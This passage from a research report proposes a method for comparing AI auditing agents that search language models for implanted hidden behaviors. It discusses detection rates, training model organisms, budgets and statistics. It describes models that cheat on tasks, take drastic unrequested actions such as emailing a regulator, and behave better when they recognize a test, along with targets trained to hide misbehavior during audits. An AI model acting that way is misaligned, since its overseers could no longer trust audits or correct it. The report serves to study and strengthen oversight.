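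In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

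Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged its argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The lower an audit's detection rate, the less a clean result tells us. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of having a serious hidden problem, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 90 percent of such problems, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. If it catches 51 percent, as AuditBench's agent did on the easiest targets, the chance falls only to 2.5 percent. If it catches 22 percent, the agent's rate on the hardest targets, the chance is still 3.9 percent.

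A real audit uses more capable agents and many more runs than one AuditBench investigation, so its detection rate could be much higher. It could also be lower if the model hides its problem better than any of the 56 targets do.

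## What would a sound comparison of two auditing agents look like?

A sound comparison would run both auditors on dozens of behaviors that neither developer has seen, include harmless models, and give each auditor the same budget. The audits would cost roughly $1,100 to $7,200, depending on the model behind the auditors. Most of the work would go into making the models to audit.

Suppose a team has built a new auditing agent and must decide whether to replace its current one. The design below is this report's proposal, not an established protocol, though many of its steps come from fuzzing.

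### The claim and the baseline

Before running anything, the team should write down its claim that, at the same cost per run, the new auditor identifies implanted behaviors more often than the old one and rarely flags a harmless model.

A sound comparison should also set the smallest difference worth detecting, and ten percentage points is a reasonable choice. If a model has a 5 percent chance of having a serious hidden problem, a clean result from an agent that catches 50 percent of such problems lowers that chance to 2.6 percent, and a clean result from one that catches 60 percent lowers it to 2.1 percent. An improvement of less than ten points would hardly change anyone's decision about the model.

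Both auditors should run on the same model, so that the comparison is between agents. The old auditor should get as many days of tuning and as many trial runs as the new one. The old auditor's developers should also check the setup before the long runs start. A check like this might have prevented much of the dispute over Neuzz.

### The models to audit

AuditBench's 14 behaviors are public, so the two teams can use them for development but not for the final test. Someone outside both teams should write 56 new behaviors and keep them secret until both auditors are final.

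Four models learn each behavior, one from documents, one from conversations, one from pairs of better and worse answers, and one by imitating another model that already has the behavior (distillation). Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Organism Lottery* why one training method isn't enough. They trained small models in seven ways to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up, and adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still revealed some versions far more easily than others, and distilled versions were usually much harder to detect.

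The team should match its targets in the same way. Otherwise, an auditor could seem especially good at auditing document-trained models just because those models show their behaviors more often.

The choice of starting model also matters. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers often implant behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, which now ranks below a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model in one independent ranking. That paper's experiments used 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, which would also suit this design.

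Before the test, the team should look for shortcuts that reveal what was implanted in a target. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a document-trained model whether it has any "surprising beliefs" often exposes an implanted fact, because of quirks in the training documents. The team should retrain any target that can be exposed this way.

Another 60 models go through the same kinds of training but learn something harmless, such as a preference for metric units. If an auditor flags none of them, its false-alarm rate is probably below 5 percent, but 60 models are too few to distinguish a rate of 2 percent from one of 6 percent.

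### Equal budgets

Each run ends when the auditor and its helper models have written 25,000 tokens, the target has replied 500 times, or the run has cost 50 cents, whichever comes first. Unlike AuditBench's limit, the token limit includes the helpers' tokens, so an auditor can't get around it by moving its reasoning to another model.

Giving both agents equal budgets can change the conclusion. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a compute-intensive addition to Petri called critique refinement. The auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the target model criticizes them and picks the one that looks most like real use. Compared with ordinary Petri at its usual 30 turns, this produced more realistic conversations with all four targets and more concerning behavior in three of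 them.

The researchers then gave ordinary Petri up to 235 turns, spread over several branches of the conversation, with three of the targets. Its most worrying branches drew more concerning behavior than critique refinement did, though they were less realistic. Without the larger budget, critique refinement would have looked better at provoking misbehavior in most of the targets.

Even then, the budgets were only roughly equal. Ordinary Petri's measured cost was 59 to 81 percent of critique refinement's. After a correction for caching, which makes it cheaper for a model to reread earlier text, ordinary Petri's cost was 10 to 30 percent higher than critique refinement's. A team should therefore decide how to count cached text before starting the comparison.

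### How many behaviors and runs?

The earlier variance formula gives the number of behaviors, K, needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 percent level:

K ≈ 7.85 × (σ_d² + 2σ_w²/r) / δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power. With σ_d at 20 points, σ_w² at its maximum of 0.25, and r at 16 runs per behavior (four on each of its four models), a 10-point difference requires 7.85 × 0.07125/0.01, or 56 behaviors. Other differences require these numbers:

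| Smallest difference to detect | Behaviors | Models with a behavior | Runs of each auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 224 | 896 | 3,584 |
| 10 points | 56 | 224 | 896 |
| 15 points | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 20 points | 14 | 56 | 224 |

The team runs a pilot to check the assumed variances. It trains AuditBench's 14 behaviors into the new starting model, in the same four ways, and runs each auditor four times on each of the 56 resulting models. It uses these runs only for planning.

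A pilot with fourteen behaviors gives a rough estimate of σ_d. If that estimate is 20 points, the true value could plausibly be between about 14 and 32. At 32, the full experiment would have only a 53 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, so a cautious team would add behaviors.

Published advice for coding agents suggests much smaller experiments. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs of each agent on a set of 500 tasks are usually enough to detect a 2-point improvement. But that calculation leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

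### Scoring and analysis

The main score should be the success rate, not a judge's rating of how worrying the transcripts are. Similarly, *How to Spot Good Fuzzing Research* (2018), a checklist from the security company Trail of Bits, ranks finding known bugs above code coverage.

Each auditor ends its run by naming one suspected behavior or reporting that it found nothing. AuditBench allows ten guesses, but with one guess, an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about only one behavior in 56.

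A judge model compares the answer with the implanted behavior, with the auditor's identity hidden, and a person rechecks 100 randomly chosen verdicts. The team should also test any judge that scores whole transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges' scores with a person's ratings of how clearly targets recognized a test. Claude Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the person's ratings when it scored only that quality, and 0.76 when it scored about 40 qualities at once. GPT-5.4, an older model, reached only 0.25 even when it scored one quality at a time.

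For the main test, the team subtracts the old auditor's success rate on each behavior from the new auditor's. If the auditors were equally good, each of the 56 differences would be as likely to be positive as negative. A program can therefore flip their signs at random 10,000 times, and the p-value is the fraction of those trials in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

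The effect size is the average difference between the two agents, with a 95 percent interval that should extend about 7 points either way. Even an observed difference of zero would be useful, because the interval would exclude a 10-point gain.

This single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the team also tests whether the new auditor is better within each of the four training methods, it should require a p-value below 0.0125 for each test.

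Finally, the team publishes the results for every model, the analysis scripts and the transcripts, so that others can rescore the transcripts when better judges appear. The transcripts also reveal the behaviors, and future models may learn from them, so the team should keep 14 of the 56 behaviors private for its next comparison.

The steps come from these sources:

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Tuning the old auditor as carefully as the new one | Fuzzing: strong, current baselines |
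| Implanted behaviors | Fuzzing: Magma's known bugs |
| Secret test behaviors | Fuzzing: programs held back to detect overfitting |
| Equal spending | Fuzzing: equal processor time |
| A pilot, a planned test and an effect size | Fuzzing and general statistics |
| Public scripts and data | Fuzzing: Schloegel and colleagues published theirs |
| Matching how often a behavior appears | AI research: Szablewski and colleagues |
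| Harmless models | AI research: the overt-saboteur test |
| Limits that include helper models | Proposed here |
| One answer per run, with the option of finding nothing | Proposed here |
| Keeping a quarter of the behaviors for the next comparison | Proposed here |

### What it would cost

The final test takes 1,792 runs on models with a behavior. Four runs of each auditor on each harmless model add 480, and the pilot adds 448, for a total of 2,720.

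An auditor that writes 25,000 tokens also has to reread the growing conversation. Suppose it makes 50 calls and the target's replies add another 50,000 tokens. It then rereads about 1.9 million tokens in all, mostly at the lower price for cached text. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these costs as of October 2026:

| Auditor model | Cost per run | 2,720 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.41 | $1,100 |
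| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.81 | $2,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.25 | $3,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $2.66 | $7,200 |

The 50-cent limit suits only Haiku, so a team using another model would have to raise it. Without caching, a Haiku run would cost about $2. Using Opus 5.5 to judge the answers would add only about $60.

Making the targets costs more. AuditBench used 40,000 documents for each behavior. If a document averages 500 tokens, writing them for 56 behaviors would cost about $5,600 at Sonnet 5.5's half-price batch rate. The team would also have to write the other training data, train 340 models and rent machines to run them. A group that can't afford this could settle for detecting differences of 20 points or more and report that limit.

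### The weakest behavior an auditor can find

Mutation testing suggests another way to compare auditors. Researchers could make many versions of the same behavior, from strong to faint and from common to rare, instead of giving each target one obvious behavior. They could then report the weakest version that each auditor finds in at least half of its runs.

Wang and colleagues moved altered models' weights partway back toward the original's, and the same method can adjust the strength:

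W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered

The model has the full behavior at q = 1 and none of it at q = 0. Halving q doesn't necessarily halve the behavior, so researchers have to measure it at each value of q.

Researchers can adjust how rare the behavior is by narrowing the circumstances that trigger it. One model might flatter everyone, another only doctors, and a third only doctors who ask about drug doses. Researchers should also test each model on prompts without the trigger, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because it may have learned to behave that way all the time.

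The rarity scale comes with a natural baseline. Imagine an auditor that sends ordinary messages at random and recognizes the behavior whenever it sees it. If the behavior appears in a share f of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| How often the behavior appears | Chance of seeing it in 50 replies | Chance of seeing it in 500 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reply in 10 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
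| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

An auditor limited to 500 replies must be choosing its questions well if it reliably finds a behavior that appears once in 10,000 ordinary replies. If it finds only behaviors that appear once in 100, it may be finding them just because it reads enough replies to come across them by chance.

In the main test, 16 versions of flattery count as one behavior because versions of the same behavior are related, just as mutants in the same function are.

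Parts of this idea appear in research from 2025 and 2026. Wang and colleagues vary strength to make models more realistic, while Szablewski and colleagues hold it constant. *CleanScore* (2026) comes closest, although it covers a different kind of audit, which tests whether a model does better on a benchmark's public questions than on altered versions of them. *CleanScore* adds artificial advantages of known sizes to real results and checks which ones the audit detects.

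With 200 questions, the audit detected a 10-point advantage at least 95 percent of the time, and on one benchmark it detected a 5-point advantage about half the time. With 100 questions, a built-in safeguard prevented it from ever detecting an advantage of up to 10 points, so a clean result would have been almost no evidence against an advantage of that size. None of these papers ranks auditing agents by the weakest behavior each one can find.

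### Targets that recognize a test

Unlike a program being fuzzed, an AI model may behave better because it is being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study in which some models said they suspected a test in 17 to 21 percent of audits. In another study, models shown a Petri audit beside a real conversation judged the audit less realistic 95 percent of the time.

Petri 2.0 has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions, adding specific names and places and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Together, the two changes cut Claude models' stated suspicion of being tested by nearly half. The filter alone cut it by a median of 37.2 percent and the new seeds alone by 21.7 percent.

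Some clues have to stay, because a scenario that tests whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority. The changes also caused some targets to overlook the better-hidden opportunities, so the auditors recorded fewer drastic actions. A lower score could therefore mean that a model declined an opportunity or that it never noticed one.

Later methods improve realism further, but targets still usually find real conversations more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how often a target picked the audit as more realistic than a real conversation, so 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Critique refinement raised this figure from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5. In their coding audits, running the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code raised the figure from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6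 but only from 2 to 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

More realistic audits don't always reveal more misbehavior. In a separate study from Anthropic, auditors received real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The realism figure rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the targets cheated on their tasks about as often as before. With critique refinement, concerning behavior rose in three targets and fell in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator unasked, that it took in dramatic situations the realistic audits never created.

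An auditor can get a higher score for concerning behavior by being more convincing or by setting up more provocative scenarios. The team should report how often targets showed signs of detecting a test with each auditor, along with the realism figure. It could also add a few targets trained to hide their concerning behavior whenever a conversation looks like a test.

### Results that age, and audits of a single model

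AI companies replace the models behind auditing agents within months. When Ahlqvist and colleagues published their results, Petri 3 had already replaced the version they tested. A stronger model might make a helpful tool unnecessary, or use a tool that a weaker model didn't use.

The team can prepare for this by making the comparison easy to repeat. Once the targets exist, rerunning it with a new auditor model costs a few thousand dollars. Anthropic made it easier to change the auditor model in Petri 3.0 by separating the auditor from the target. Running part of the original experiment with a second auditor model would also show whether the new agent's advantage depends on the first model.

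A harder problem is that a real audit usually concerns one model, and the auditor's overall success rate may not apply to it. An auditor that succeeds in 60 percent of its runs may have a 60 percent chance on every model, or it may always succeed on some models and always fail on the rest. In the second case, repeating a failed audit won't help. The published results for each model show which case is closer to the truth, but not which group a new model belongs to.

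An auditor could learn more by also auditing altered copies of the model. The developer would implant behaviors of different strengths in the copies and mix them with the original, so that the auditor didn't know which was which. If the auditor found nothing in the original but found, in most of the copies, behaviors that appear once in 1,000 replies, the clean result for the original would deserve more trust. It would still be weak evidence about problems unlike the implanted ones.

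### When lighter standards are enough

Most auditing work doesn't need an experiment like this. If an auditor finds that a model deletes safety logs, and others can reproduce the behavior, the developer has to fix the model, whether the auditor found it through a clever method or by luck on its thousandth run. Requiring 56 behaviors and a significance test before anyone could report the finding would only delay the fix.

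Researchers with a new idea also need quick, cheap trials. A few runs on AuditBench's public models are enough to justify dropping a tool that produces nonsense or giving another a proper test. Even the fuzz-evaluator's *Fuzzing Evaluation Guidelines*, which grew out of the survey by Schloegel and colleagues, allow researchers to depart from them for good reasons and call for case-by-case judgment.

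An exploratory finding needs confirmation on fresh data, because a long search will turn up patterns by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search for features of test questions that are associated with a language model's errors. The errors were shuffled at random, so any pattern the search found had to be false. On one benchmark, the search still reported at least one pattern in 9.8 percent of attempts. Requiring the pattern to reappear in questions set aside beforehand lowered the rate to 3.7 percent.

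The equivalent check for an auditor's finding is to sample the target again in the same situation, and then in a few similar ones. This can show that the problem is real, but only a controlled comparison can show that another auditor would have missed it.
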